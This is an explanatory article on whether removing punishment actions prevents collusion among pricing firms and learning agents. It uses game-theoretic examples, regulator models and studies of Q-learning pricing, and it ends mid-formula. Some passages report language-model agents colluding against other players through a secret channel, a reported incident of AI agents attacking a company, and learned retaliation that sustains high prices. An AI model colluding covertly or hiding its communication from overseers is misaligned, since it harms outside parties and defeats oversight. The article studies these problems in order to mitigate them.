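# Removing punishment actions to prevent collusion between agents

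## How punishment can sustain collusion, and what removing an action changes

Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents taking part at the expense of someone outside the group. The agents may be firms that set prices, bidders in an auction, or computer programs that act for either, and the outsiders are usually buyers who pay too much. Competition law usually bans explicit agreements to collude, but firms that meet repeatedly in the same market can sometimes keep prices high without talking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), explains that each firm usually keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts.

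If fear of retaliation keeps a price up, a regulator or the designer of the agents' trading system might try removing the means of retaliation. Whether this works depends mostly on what the agents can still do to each other afterwards, and a little game theory is enough to see most of the possibilities.

### Two sellers and two prices

Suppose that two sellers offer the same product. Each month each of them chooses a high or a low price without seeing the other's choice. One seller's monthly profit depends on both choices (the numbers are invented for illustration):

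| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 10 | 1 |
| Seller charges low | 16 | 4 |

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take at a given moment. Here, that set contains two prices. An action restriction is a rule or technical limit that removes actions from the set.

If the sellers meet only once, both charge the low price, because it earns more whatever the rival does: 16 against 10 if the rival charges high, and 4 against 1 if the rival charges low. The pair of low prices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. A price above the equilibrium price of this single encounter is supra-competitive. If both sellers charged the high price, each would earn 10 instead of 4, but the buyers would be worse off. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran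 and Paleja, 2026) defines collusion using the same benchmark: the agents earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, while a third party is worse off than it would be there.

If the sellers meet repeatedly, however, each can make today's price depend on what happened before. This is a repeated game, in which the same agents play the same interaction, called the stage game, many times. A deviation is a departure from the collusive pattern for immediate gain. A punishment is an action that another agent takes because of the deviation and that lowers the deviator's payoff.

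How much a future punishment matters to an agent depends on the agent's discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives the next period's payoff relative to this one's. With δ = 0.6, a profit of 10 next period is worth 6 now. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely at interest rate R per period and faces no risk, δ equals 1/(1 + R).

### The condition for collusion to last

Under the simplest threat, both sellers charge the high price until one of them deviates, then both charge the low price forever. Let C be a seller's payoff per period from colluding, D its payoff in the one period when it deviates, and P its payoff per period under punishment. In the table above, C = 10, D = 16 and P = 4.

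A seller that always colludes earns C now, δC next period, δ²C in the period after that, and so on, which adds up to

C / (1 − δ).

A seller that deviates earns D once and P in every later period:

D + δP / (1 − δ).

Colluding is at least as good as deviating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns this into C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

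The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ that sustains this arrangement. Its numerator is the one-off gain from deviating, and its denominator is that gain plus C − P, the amount a punished seller loses per period compared with collusion. A larger gain from deviating raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it.

Ivaldi and colleagues work through the standard case in which two identical sellers split a profit equally, a seller that undercuts the other takes all of it for one period, and neither earns anything in a price war. C is then half of D, P is zero, and the threshold is 0.5. With n sellers, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/n, or about 0.67 for three, because each seller has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting.

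A discount factor above the threshold makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is little help in predicting which of the possible outcomes an industry will settle on. High prices also don't always depend on a threat of punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites pricing algorithms that reached supra-competitive prices with no ability to punish. The simple example has a sharp line between full collusion and none, but more generally there is a middle range of discount factors in which sellers can sustain some prices above the competitive level but not the highest one. A restriction that makes the top price unsustainable may therefore leave them colluding at a lower one. Economists often measure such intermediate outcomes with a collusion index, which is average profit minus Nash profit, divided by monopoly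 profit minus Nash profit. If the two sellers averaged 7 each, with a Nash profit of 4 and a monopoly profit of 10, the index would be (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.5.

### Why the threat has to be credible

All of this assumes that the others will actually punish a deviation. Ivaldi and colleagues give two conditions for the threat to work. The loss must be large enough to deter, and once somebody has deviated, the others must find it in their own interest to retaliate. A permanent return to low prices easily meets the second condition because it repeats the Nash equilibrium, where a seller that raised its price alone would see its payoff drop from 4 to 1. Harsher retaliation is less credible because a firm that sells below cost to hurt a rival also hurts itself, and the rival may reasonably wonder how long it will continue.

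Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed how such threats can still be credible. His penal code assigns every player a punishment path, and a player who departs from any prescribed path, including its own punishment or its part in punishing someone else, triggers its own punishment from the beginning. He also proved that each player has a worst credible punishment, and that these punishments are enough to sustain any outcome that more complicated credible threats could sustain.

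So P in the formula should be the worst punishment that the agents can credibly carry out with the actions they have. Restricting their actions affects collusion if it changes P, C or D, but removing an action they were not relying on has no effect.

### Removing one punishment, then another

Each seller can now also press a button that takes 4 from its rival's profit and costs the presser nothing. After a deviation, the other seller charges the low price and presses the button every month, which holds the deviator to P = 0. The threat is credible because pressing is free and the punisher has no reason to stop, though only just, since it has no direct reason to continue either. The critical discount factor is (16 − 10)/(16 − 0) = 0.375.

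Now a regulator disables the button. The sellers can still go back to competing, which gives P = 4 and a threshold of 6/12 = 0.5. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 are still above the threshold, so buyers go on paying the high price.

The regulator next tries a rule that guarantees each seller 7 per month during a price war. Such a rule can leave the other payoffs unchanged if sellers have more than two prices to choose from. A seller can then deviate by pricing slightly below the high price, which wins most of the customers and earns 16, while a price war pushes the price much lower. A minimum price between those two levels still allows the undercutting but makes the price war less severe. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2018) models such a price floor in public procurement, where firms bid to supply a government. The floor raises the worst payoff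 a cartel can impose on a member from zero to a positive amount. In the example, P = 7 gives a threshold of 6/9, or about 0.667, so sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 can no longer sustain the high price.

The same comparison can be made in money. At δ = 0.6, colluding forever is worth 10/0.4 = 25 today.

| Rule in force | D | P | Critical discount factor | Value of deviating at δ = 0.6 | Do the sellers still collude? |
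|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button available | 16 | 0 | 0.375 | 16 | Yes |
| Button removed | 16 | 4 | 0.5 | 22 | Yes |
| Price war limited to P = 7 | 16 | 7 | 0.667 | 26.5 | No |
| Same limit, but undercutting also earns less | 12 | 7 | 0.4 | 22.5 | Yes |

(The last row is the backfire case, discussed below.)

The more patient the firms are, the further the regulator has to raise the punishment payoff P. Collusion at the high price fails only if P is greater than D − (D − C)/δ. At δ = 0.6, P has to exceed 6. At δ = 0.99, which is plausible for firms that reprice every month, P has to exceed about 9.94, when collusion itself pays 10. A punishment that lowers the deviator's payoff by only about 0.06 per month can then sustain collusion, because it goes on forever. This is an example of a general result called the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith,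 1994) discusses a form in which nearly any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium among sufficiently patient players, provided each player gets more than the payoff the others cannot push it below. Restricting actions raises that guaranteed payoff but does little to prevent outcomes well above it.

Agents can also make up for a milder punishment with a longer one. The thresholds in the table assume that punishment lasts forever, but real price wars end. Suppose the sellers return to colluding after a fixed number of months. At δ = 0.6, with the button available, one month at P = 0 costs a deviator 0.6 × 10 = 6 in today's terms, which exactly cancels its gain of 6. With the button gone, one month at P = 4 costs only 3.6, two months cost 5.76 and three cost about 7.06, so the sellers need a three-month price war. With P = 7, even an endless price war costs only 4.5, which is too little to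 deter deviation.

Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2012), in *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability*, study this substitution in general. In their model, firms choose how long to punish, but a firm's profit in any one period cannot fall below a lower bound. The bound can be negative, which permits some loss, and can come from demand, financiers or regulation. Under some conditions, which the paper specifies, longer punishment fully makes up for the lost severity. Otherwise, the critical discount factor stays strictly higher than it would be without the bound, because firms give less weight to losses further in the future.

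Petrol prices in Quebec offer some evidence that firms make up for milder punishments by making them longer. After a fierce price war in the summer of 1996, the provincial government gave in to lobbying by independent retailers and set a price floor equal to the wholesale price plus transport and taxes. *Testing Optimal Punishment Mechanisms Under Price Regulation* (Gagné, van Norden and Versaevel, 2003) analysed weekly prices in Montreal from 1994 to 2001 and found that price wars became less intense under the floor but that their expected duration rose. According to Billette de Villemeur and colleagues, the 2006 version of this work put the net effect on average margins near zero. Nobody observed an agreement or a punishment; a statistical model sorted the weeks into two regimes, and the interpretation of one of them as retaliation comes from the theory. Still, one would expect this pattern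 if the floor limited how severely stations could punish each other and they responded by punishing for longer.

Firms can also get around a restriction by punishing in a market it doesn't cover. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of two firms that are alone in one market and face a third competitor in another. Collusion in the three-firm market alone requires a discount factor of at least 0.67. But the two firms can make cheating in either market end collusion in both, and give the third firm a larger share to keep it from cheating. Collusion in both markets then requires a discount factor of only 0.6. This suggests that a restriction on one market may be less effective than expected if the same firms meet in others.

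### When a restriction makes collusion easier

The minimum price in the third row of the table left undercutting as profitable as before, but a higher or cruder rule might make it less profitable. Suppose the rule still guarantees P = 7 but also prevents a deviator from cutting its price far enough to take most of the market, so that D falls from 16 to 12. The threshold is now (12 − 10)/(12 − 7) = 0.4. The price war is a milder punishment than it was without the rule, but a seller also gains much less by undercutting, and the second effect is larger. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 collude again, and collusion is easier to sustain than it was with no price rule, when the threshold was 0.5.

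The break-even point in this example is D = 13. If the rule raises P from 4 to 7, collusion becomes harder to sustain when D stays above 13 and easier when the rule pushes D below 13. Chassang and Ortner similarly warn that, in their model, a minimum price well above the lowest winning bid may strengthen the cartel.

Limits on how much firms can produce pose the same problem. A firm with little spare capacity gains less by undercutting because it can't serve the customers it would win, and for the same reason it can't do much to punish other firms. Ivaldi and colleagues call the overall effect ambiguous when all firms face the same limits. But if a firm's rivals could already serve the whole market without it, their power to punish is at its maximum, and extra capacity only adds to the temptation to cheat. A rule that trimmed excess capacity in such a market would therefore make collusion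 easier.

Unequal capacity limits have a more predictable effect. If two sellers have different capacities and the smaller one cannot serve the market alone, the critical discount factor in the same report equals the larger seller's share of total capacity. It rises from 0.5 when capacities are equal to 0.67 when one seller has twice the capacity of the other, because the larger seller gains more by undercutting and its rival can punish it less.

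### Dedicated and ordinary punishments

The button in the example is a dedicated punishment action, whose only use is to harm another agent. Designers of artificial environments build such actions, for example a fine that one player can impose on another or a beam that freezes another player for a few turns. Removing a dedicated action changes P but not C or D, so the backfire described above cannot occur. At worst, collusion continues because the agents have another punishment that is severe enough.

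Most real punishments are ordinary actions with legitimate uses. A seller can cut its price to deviate from collusion, to retaliate against a rival that deviated, or to compete honestly. A rule against price cuts that prevented retaliation would tend to prevent deviation and honest competition too. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that a firm can also punish a partner in a joint venture by investing less in it, which may look like an ordinary business decision from outside.

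Some cases fall between ordinary actions and dedicated punishments. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, a European competition case, a group of shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the ships of one targeted company. Carrying cargo cheaply is an ordinary action, but choosing the ship and route to hurt one particular firm is close to a dedicated punishment. A narrow rule could in principle forbid the targeting and still allow cheap freight.

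Removing a punishment can make useful cooperation harder to sustain, as well as collusion. If we ignore the buyers, the two-seller game is a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate. Many useful arrangements have the same form. *Repeated Games With Intervention* (2011) studies users of a communication network and adds a device that can interfere with their traffic if they misbehave. In its example, the extra punishment lowers the discount factor needed for cooperation, which is the intended effect. Removing the device would raise that threshold again, just as disabling the button does for the sellers.

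### Removing, fining, hiding and slowing down

Removing an action is one of several ways to interfere with punishment, and they work on different parts of the problem.

A fine changes the action's payoff but leaves the action in the action space. If the regulator charges a seller 5 each time it presses the button, the seller can still press it. The fine first weakens the credibility of the threat, because punishing now lowers the punisher's own payoff. Patient agents may pay the fine anyway if backing down would bring punishment on themselves, as under a penal code. Sivachandran and Paleja apply the same idea to learning agents. They subtract a penalty from an agent's reward, and the penalty grows with the difference between how the agent acts after a rival's deviation and how it acts after cooperation. The agent can still retaliate, but the penalty gives it less reason to learn to do so.

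Hiding information makes it harder to tell whether anyone has deviated, without changing the available actions or their payoffs. An auctioneer does this by taking sealed bids and not publishing them afterwards. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues take from earlier work, two sellers see only their own sales, and demand vanishes in any given period with probability μ. A seller with no customers cannot know whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. It has to start a price war in either case, since otherwise cheating would go unpunished. Price wars therefore break out even when nobody has cheated, which makes collusion less profitable and raises the critical discount factor from 0.5 to 1/(2(1 − μ)), or 0.625 when μ = 0.2. If μ is 0.5 or more, collusion cannot be sustained, however patient the sellers are.

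Slowing sellers' responses delays the punishment without making it less severe or less visible. If each seller must keep its price fixed for T periods, a deviator keeps its gain for all T periods before anyone can respond. The minimum discount factor that sustains collusion becomes the T-th root of its previous value. In the two-seller game with P = 4, it rises from 0.5 to 0.71 when prices last two months and to 0.79 when they last three. A two-month price freeze would therefore end collusion at the high price between sellers with a discount factor of 0.6, whereas disabling the button did not. Buyers can sometimes create the delay themselves. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the United States government's practice of buying vaccines in bulk, which increases what a supplier can gain by deviating on a single contract and postpones the other suppliers' next chance to punish it.

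## Formal models of a regulator who forbids actions

Computer scientists began studying rules that remove actions partly to keep robots out of each other's way. In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that the designer of a multi-agent system should give it social laws, similar to traffic laws. A social law is a list of prohibitions, each naming an action and the circumstances in which no agent may take it. In one of their examples, mobile robots travel on a grid, and if the law fixes the direction of travel in each part of the grid, they can avoid collisions without negotiating or waiting for a central controller.

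A law against all movement would also prevent collisions, so Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for laws that are useful as well as safe. Under a useful law, an agent can get from any important state to any other by a legal plan, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. They proved that finding such a law is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large system.

Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek, Michael Wooldridge and others treat such laws more abstractly in later work on normative systems. One simple way to write a normative system is as a function η that maps a state s and an agent i to η(s, i), the set of actions that i may not take in s. The function must leave every agent at least one legal action in every state so that every agent can obey it.

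### A law against retaliation

The actions such a law can forbid depend on the information in the state. The two sellers from the previous section earn 10 each at the high price and 4 each at the low one, while a seller that undercuts earns 16 and leaves its rival with 1. If the state includes only current costs and demand, the law has to treat a low price the same way whether the seller is punishing a rival or competing honestly. If the state also includes last month's prices, the law can be narrower, for example by requiring a seller that has just been undercut to charge the high price again.

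This stops retaliation completely. A seller that undercuts now earns 16 every month instead of 10, so collusion at the high price fails however patient the sellers are. Both charge the low price from the start, because a seller that charged the high price and was undercut would be stuck earning 1.

Buyers do well in the example, but the law also stops a firm from matching a competitor's better offer. In a real market, a firm could cut its price a month before everyone else, capture the market, and then raise its price slightly while its rivals were unable to respond. A milder law might ban retaliation for only one month. The deviator then earns 16 twice before the price war starts, as under the two-month price freeze in the previous section, and the critical discount factor is again 0.71.

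The models also differ in whether agents can disobey a prohibition. A trading platform can reject a forbidden order, which removes the action. A firm can usually disobey a regulator and face the consequences, and researchers on normative systems have studied when agents have reason to comply. A prohibition backed only by a known fine changes payoffs instead of removing the action, like the penalties that Sivachandran and Paleja impose on retaliation.

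### A definition of collusion for learning agents

A social law needs a goal, and avoiding collusion is harder to specify than avoiding collisions. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) offers a general definition of collusion for learning agents, using partially observable stochastic games. At each step of such a game, each agent receives its own observation of the world's state, which may be incomplete, and then picks an action. The actions together determine the agents' rewards and the next state. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen so far, and its utility U is its expected discounted sum of rewards when all agents follow a given joint policy.

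The definition compares a joint policy π′ with a baseline joint policy π. In the form that Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, give it, π′ is weakly collusive for a group C of at least two colluders against a separate, non-empty group V of victims if

U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j in C, and

U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i in V.

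It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria. The definition doesn't require secret agreement or intent to harm. Foxabbott and colleagues left out both conditions because the damage is the same without them, and because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

If we count the buyers as agents and take low prices every month as the baseline, high prices backed by the threat of a permanent price war are weakly collusive at any discount factor. They are strongly collusive only if the sellers are patient enough for the threat to work, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. So removing a punishment can turn strong collusion into weak collusion. The high prices still benefit the sellers at the buyers' expense, but each seller now has a reason to abandon them. A perfectly rational seller would do so, but a learning algorithm might never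 discover that undercutting is more profitable.

Whether a joint policy counts as collusive under this definition depends on the baseline. Suppose the sellers start at high prices and then begin to compete. The buyers all gain and the sellers both lose, so the new joint policy is weakly collusive for the buyers against the sellers, although the buyers have done nothing except pay less. A regulator who used this definition would need to decide separately which baseline is acceptable. Sivachandran and Paleja always use the one-shot Nash equilibrium as the baseline.

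*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) applies the weak definition to language models playing *Liar's Bar*, a bluffing card game. Players claim that the cards they put down are of a certain kind. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and a player caught bluffing risks elimination. When two of the four players had a secret channel, their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game, while the other two players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06, so both inequalities hold. The paper doesn't test for strong collusion, because language models need not play Nash equilibria and checking would take a separate analysis.

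The two partners gained mainly by not challenging each other. They bluffed about as often as before, but the share of claims they challenged dropped from 97.6% to 30.7%, and most of their secret messages contained a promise not to challenge. Removing the harmful action, the challenge, would do little to restore fair play because challenges limit bluffing. A rule aimed at their agreement not to challenge would instead have to remove the option to pass, which would also force players to challenge claims they believed.

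Rose and colleagues object that the definition requires the analyst to know every agent's utility, and it isn't clear that language models have coherent utilities. They also object that it fixes who is a colluder and who is a victim, although agents can change roles during a game. Finally, the injured party may not be one of the agents. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, which left no agent worse off. They prefer to define collusion as communication within a group that leads its members to take harmful actions, with an outside party such as the platform's operator deciding which actions are harmful. Watching another agent's past actions counts as communication, so their definition can still cover sellers who never exchange a message.

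It is less clear how much this helps a regulator who wants to remove punishments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey, describes what appears to be the framework of Foxabbott and colleagues. According to the survey, preventing collusion in this framework means changing parts of the game, such as the agents' actions, observations or rewards, and the work tries only a few such changes in toy games. The abstract by Foxabbott and colleagues reports theoretical and experimental support for three interventions but doesn't name them. That is some evidence that redesigning a game can reduce collusion, but not that removing punishment in particular does.

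### A governor that searches for restrictions

Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, models the regulator as a governor that watches the system and decides which actions each agent may take next. The governor chooses these restrictions to maximise a "governance utility", which can represent any system-level objective. It doesn't pay or fine agents, and it doesn't need to know how they work inside. Oesterle argues that governing by rewards requires comparing rewards between agents and assumes unlimited resources to hand out. The other common approach, giving agents special abilities to cooperate, only works if someone can alter the agents' policies and the agents want to cooperate.

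His recurring example of improvement through restriction is Braess' paradox, in which closing a road speeds up traffic. In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute per hundred cars. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an instant shortcut opens that lets drivers take only the narrow roads. All 4,000 do so, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better by switching alone, because going back to a wide road would take 45 + 40 = 85 minutes. Closing the shortcut saves everyone 15 minutes.

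The shortcut does harm because each driver who takes it slows everyone else on the narrow roads and ignores that delay. Removing an action can therefore lead to a better equilibrium if that action tempted agents away from the better outcome. The same reasoning applies to the two sellers, but there the better outcome for the agents is perfect collusion. If the governor forbids the low price, it removes the deviation, and both sellers earn 10 instead of 4.

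A governor's general problem of finding a good restriction is equivalent to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in an environment that keeps changing, and Oesterle expects no efficient method for solving it. He therefore develops methods for special cases, including eliminating actions, reinforcement learning by the governor, and exhaustive search. For games with continuous actions, he and Guni Sharon look for the restriction that produces the best Nash equilibrium when applied equally to every player. They search through candidate restrictions using an "oracle", a procedure that returns the equilibrium of each restricted game. Oesterle tested these methods on traffic networks and the Cournot game, among others, and reports significant gains in social welfare over the same systems without restrictions.

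In the Cournot game, the outcome depends heavily on what the governor maximises. Firms choose quantities instead of prices, and the market price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms with no costs sell at a price of 120 minus their combined output. (These numbers are illustrative, not Oesterle's.) The buyers' surplus is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Output each firm may choose | Equilibrium output per firm | Price | Combined profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
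|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 40 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| At most 30 | 30 | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| At least 50 | 50 | 20 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Oesterle uses "social welfare" in its usual sense, the aggregate utility of all agents in the system. If the firms are the only agents, a governor with that objective would cap output at 30 and create the monopoly outcome that a competition authority exists to prevent. A governor that also counted the buyers would require more output, and the method of restriction does not favour either objective.

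A regulator can also remove only punishment in this game, by capping each firm's output at 40 units. Suppose first that there is no cap, and that the firms agree to each produce 30 units a month, earning 1,800. A firm that deviates does best by producing 45, which earns it 2,025. The firms can deter this by agreeing that, after any deviation, both will produce 50 for a month, earning only 1,000 each, before they return to 30. This works at any discount factor above about 0.28. The cap rules out this punishment. Each firm can then earn at least 1,600 whatever the other does, and the critical discount factor rises to 0.5. The cap does not affect competition between the firms, because competing firms would produce 40 each anyway.

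The single-round equilibrium is 40 units per firm with or without this cap, so a governor that judged restrictions by that equilibrium would see no benefit in the cap. To see the benefit, it would need to model the repeated game, including the threats that the firms never have to carry out.

### Forbidding harm

A simpler idea is to forbid actions that harm other people. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. One can turn this into a no-harm principle for games, under which an agent may not take an action if, with everyone else's choices held fixed, another available action would have left somebody else better off.

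The principle works well against actions that serve only to punish. It forbids pressing the button in the previous section, which took 4 from a rival's profit and helped nobody. It would forbid a beam that freezes another player for the same reason, though this could also remove a threat that sustains useful cooperation.

The principle fails in the pricing game. A seller that charges the low price always harms its rival. The rival earns 1 instead of 10 if the rival charges the high price, and 4 instead of 16 if the rival charges the low price. If only the sellers count, the principle forbids the low price and forces them to collude. If the buyers count too, the principle also forbids the high price, because it always makes them pay more. This leaves no legal action, which violates the one condition every normative system must meet.

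We could instead measure harm against the competitive outcome, in which each seller earns 4. Charging the low price to match a low-priced rival is then harmless, and two sellers that both charge the high price harm the buyers. But undercutting a high-priced rival leaves that rival with 1, below the competitive 4, so the rule still forbids the undercutting that would break up a cartel. To avoid this, the rule has to exclude losses that a rival could have avoided by lowering its own price.

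Mill made a similar exception. He thought that disappointed competitors have no right to protection from this kind of suffering, and that society should step in only against methods such as fraud, treachery and force. Competition law likewise doesn't usually treat sales lost to a better offer as an injury. But with this exception, the principle no longer identifies which price cuts are punishments, because it permits any better offer, whether the seller means to win customers or to discipline a rival. The approach of Rose and colleagues has the same problem in pricing, since the outside party would have to label a low price as harmful or harmless before knowing why the seller chose it.

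### What the regulator has to know

The cap on output worked because it was set at exactly the competitive quantity. If the regulator sets it at 35 instead of 40, both firms produce 35 and the price rises from 40 to 50, even if they were never colluding. If the regulator sets it at 50, the firms can still punish each other by flooding the market, so the cap does not deter collusion at 30. To find the right number, the regulator needs to know demand and costs, which firms generally know better and have reason to misstate.

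If the firms are already colluding, a governor that learns by observation may also mistake their output of 30 units each for normal competition. If it sets the cap accordingly, it makes the cartel permanent, and the firms no longer need threats. Experimenting with different restrictions could reveal more, but patient firms might notice and adjust their behavior to get the rule they prefer.

A regulator who knew everything could also ban the collusive action directly. In the example, requiring each firm to produce at least 40 units would prevent collusion at 30, whatever the firms threatened. This takes the same knowledge as the cap, but a mistake has different consequences. Too high a minimum would make firms produce more than they would under competition, and could force a firm with higher costs to sell at a loss. So the case for removing punishments has to be practical, for example that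 a punishment is easier to recognise than an excessive price, or safer to ban.

Applying the same rule to every firm is attractive for legal reasons and makes a rule easier to find, but it can affect firms very differently. Suppose that one of the two firms still has no costs while the other pays 30 per unit. Without a cap they produce 50 and 20 units, and the price is 50. A common cap of 40 binds only the lower-cost firm, which cuts back to 40. The other firm expands to 25, and the price rises to 55. Separate caps of 50 and 20 would leave the competitive outputs unchanged, but the regulator would need to know each firm's costs, and a firm that wants a looser cap has an incentive to lie about them. Oesterle gives fairness between unlike agents as one reason for studying restrictions, and compares them with reward-based governance on both fairness and effectiveness.

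Restrictions also take away options that agents may need later. The cap of 40 does no harm while demand stays the same. If demand grows so that the price becomes 150 minus combined output, competing firms would produce 50 each and sell at 50, but the cap holds them to 40 each and raises the price to 70. Oesterle's governor can change the restriction as conditions change, but it then has to distinguish a rise in demand from a punishment, since both look like a sudden increase in output.

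Researchers have tried to limit this loss of freedom by looking for laws that forbid as little as possible. David Fitoussi and Tennenholtz later studied minimal social laws, which achieve their purpose but would fail if the designer relaxed them. Oesterle weighs the degree of restriction against the improvement it brings. However, the number of forbidden actions is only a rough guide to how much harm a law does. In the two-seller game, banning either price removes one of two actions, but banning the high price gives buyers the competitive price, while banning the low price guarantees them the collusive one.

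## Pricing agents trained not to retaliate

The sellers in the earlier sections know the rules of their game and can work out which threats to believe. Pricing software can instead learn from experience, which economists have studied mostly with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state (what the program currently observes) and an action. The entry is an estimate of the total discounted profit from taking that action now and the actions with the highest estimates afterwards.

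After each period, the program updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest estimate in the new state).

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. Suppose one of the two sellers from the first section has δ = 0.6 and α = 0.15, and values undercutting at 20. It undercuts, earns 16 and starts a price war that it values at 10. The new experience gives a value of 16 + 0.6 × 10 = 22, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 22 = 20.3. Every other entry stays the same.

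The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, because otherwise it would never learn about the alternatives. It makes these random choices less often as training goes on.

### What happened after a forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two such programs in a simulated market for similar products. Each program chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price of about 1.47 to slightly above the monopoly price of about 1.92. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 225 states and each program's table had 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market. Training stopped when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods, typically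 after several hundred thousand to several million periods.

The programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level. The collusion index ended up between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, and at 85% in the setting the paper examines most closely. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to do so. For one period it charged the price that earned the most against its rival's current price, then both programs returned to their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The rival dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, and the size of the original cut made little difference. The undercutting program typically lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit, and undercutting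 was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period before prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that this pattern is consistent with punishment and would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs and found the same pattern. The one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. In 960 pairs, however, the rival also cut its price in response to a forced price rise. In 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so the market would have recovered from any disturbance. The paper also calculated each program's best long-run strategy against its trained partner, allowing for the partner's reactions. Switching to it would have raised profit by 17.5%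 on average, or by 10.4% in five pairs trained with the original stopping rule.

A rival's price cut after a deviation is still a punishment in the sense used here, and a penal code may also punish price rises. But these punishments deterred only a simple deviation. The programs did not try better ones, so prices stayed high partly because the programs had not learned how to profit from lowering them. Stopping the retaliation would not necessarily change that.

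### Faster learners

Q-learning is also slow. With one price change per hour, a million periods would take more than a century. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic, a newer method that replaces Q-learning's table with neural networks. It can choose any price in a range, and what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. Frick trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 periods each, just under six years at one price change per hour.

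The collusion index ranged from 10% to 60%, with a mean of about 30%. Random prices would have given about 40%, so the price level alone is weak evidence of what the agents had learned. Frick therefore forced an agent in each trained pair to undercut for one period, as in the earlier experiment. Learned punishments made the undercutting unprofitable in 36% of the tests. In those cases the rival punished for one period, and the two agents then raised their prices gradually by matching each other.

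In the other 64% of simulations, undercutting was profitable. In about a fifth of these, the agents punished undercutting too weakly to deter it, and in much of the rest they seem to have charged high prices regardless of what their rival did. The gain was typically only hundredths of a percent, partly because the test spreads the proceeds of a single period over 100 periods. An agent that kept undercutting an unresponsive rival could gain much more.

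Calvano and the same co-authors later called collusion genuine if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains it, and spurious if the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses the same distinction in its theory of how Q-learning firms get stuck at high prices. Frick's simulations contain both kinds, and a remedy that targets punishment should work directly only on genuine collusion.

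### A penalty on retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja treat the learned responses as a penal code of the kind Abreu described and try to train agents not to use it. Their penalty on retaliation, mentioned in the first section, is half of a method called CURB ("Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection").

CURB first sorts the rival's recent prices into cooperation and defection. In the experiments, it looks back over 500 periods and counts a price below the median as a defection. It then compares the agent's prices just after the rival cooperated with its prices just after the rival defected. The measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all prices, of the absolute difference between the probabilities of charging that price in the two situations. If an agent charges the high price 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after defection,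 and the low price otherwise, the distance is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. A distance of 0 means the agent ignores defection, and a distance of 1 means it never charges the same price in the two situations.

In every period, CURB subtracts a penalty from the agent's profit before the agent learns from it. The penalty is this distance multiplied by λ, which sets the penalty's strength. With three or more sellers, CURB uses the largest distance toward any rival. An agent that always charges the competitive price has a distance of 0 and receives no penalty.

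To work out how large λ has to be, the paper first shows that a punishment strong enough to sustain collusion must produce a distance of at least

ε* = (1 − δ)Δ / (r_max − r_min).

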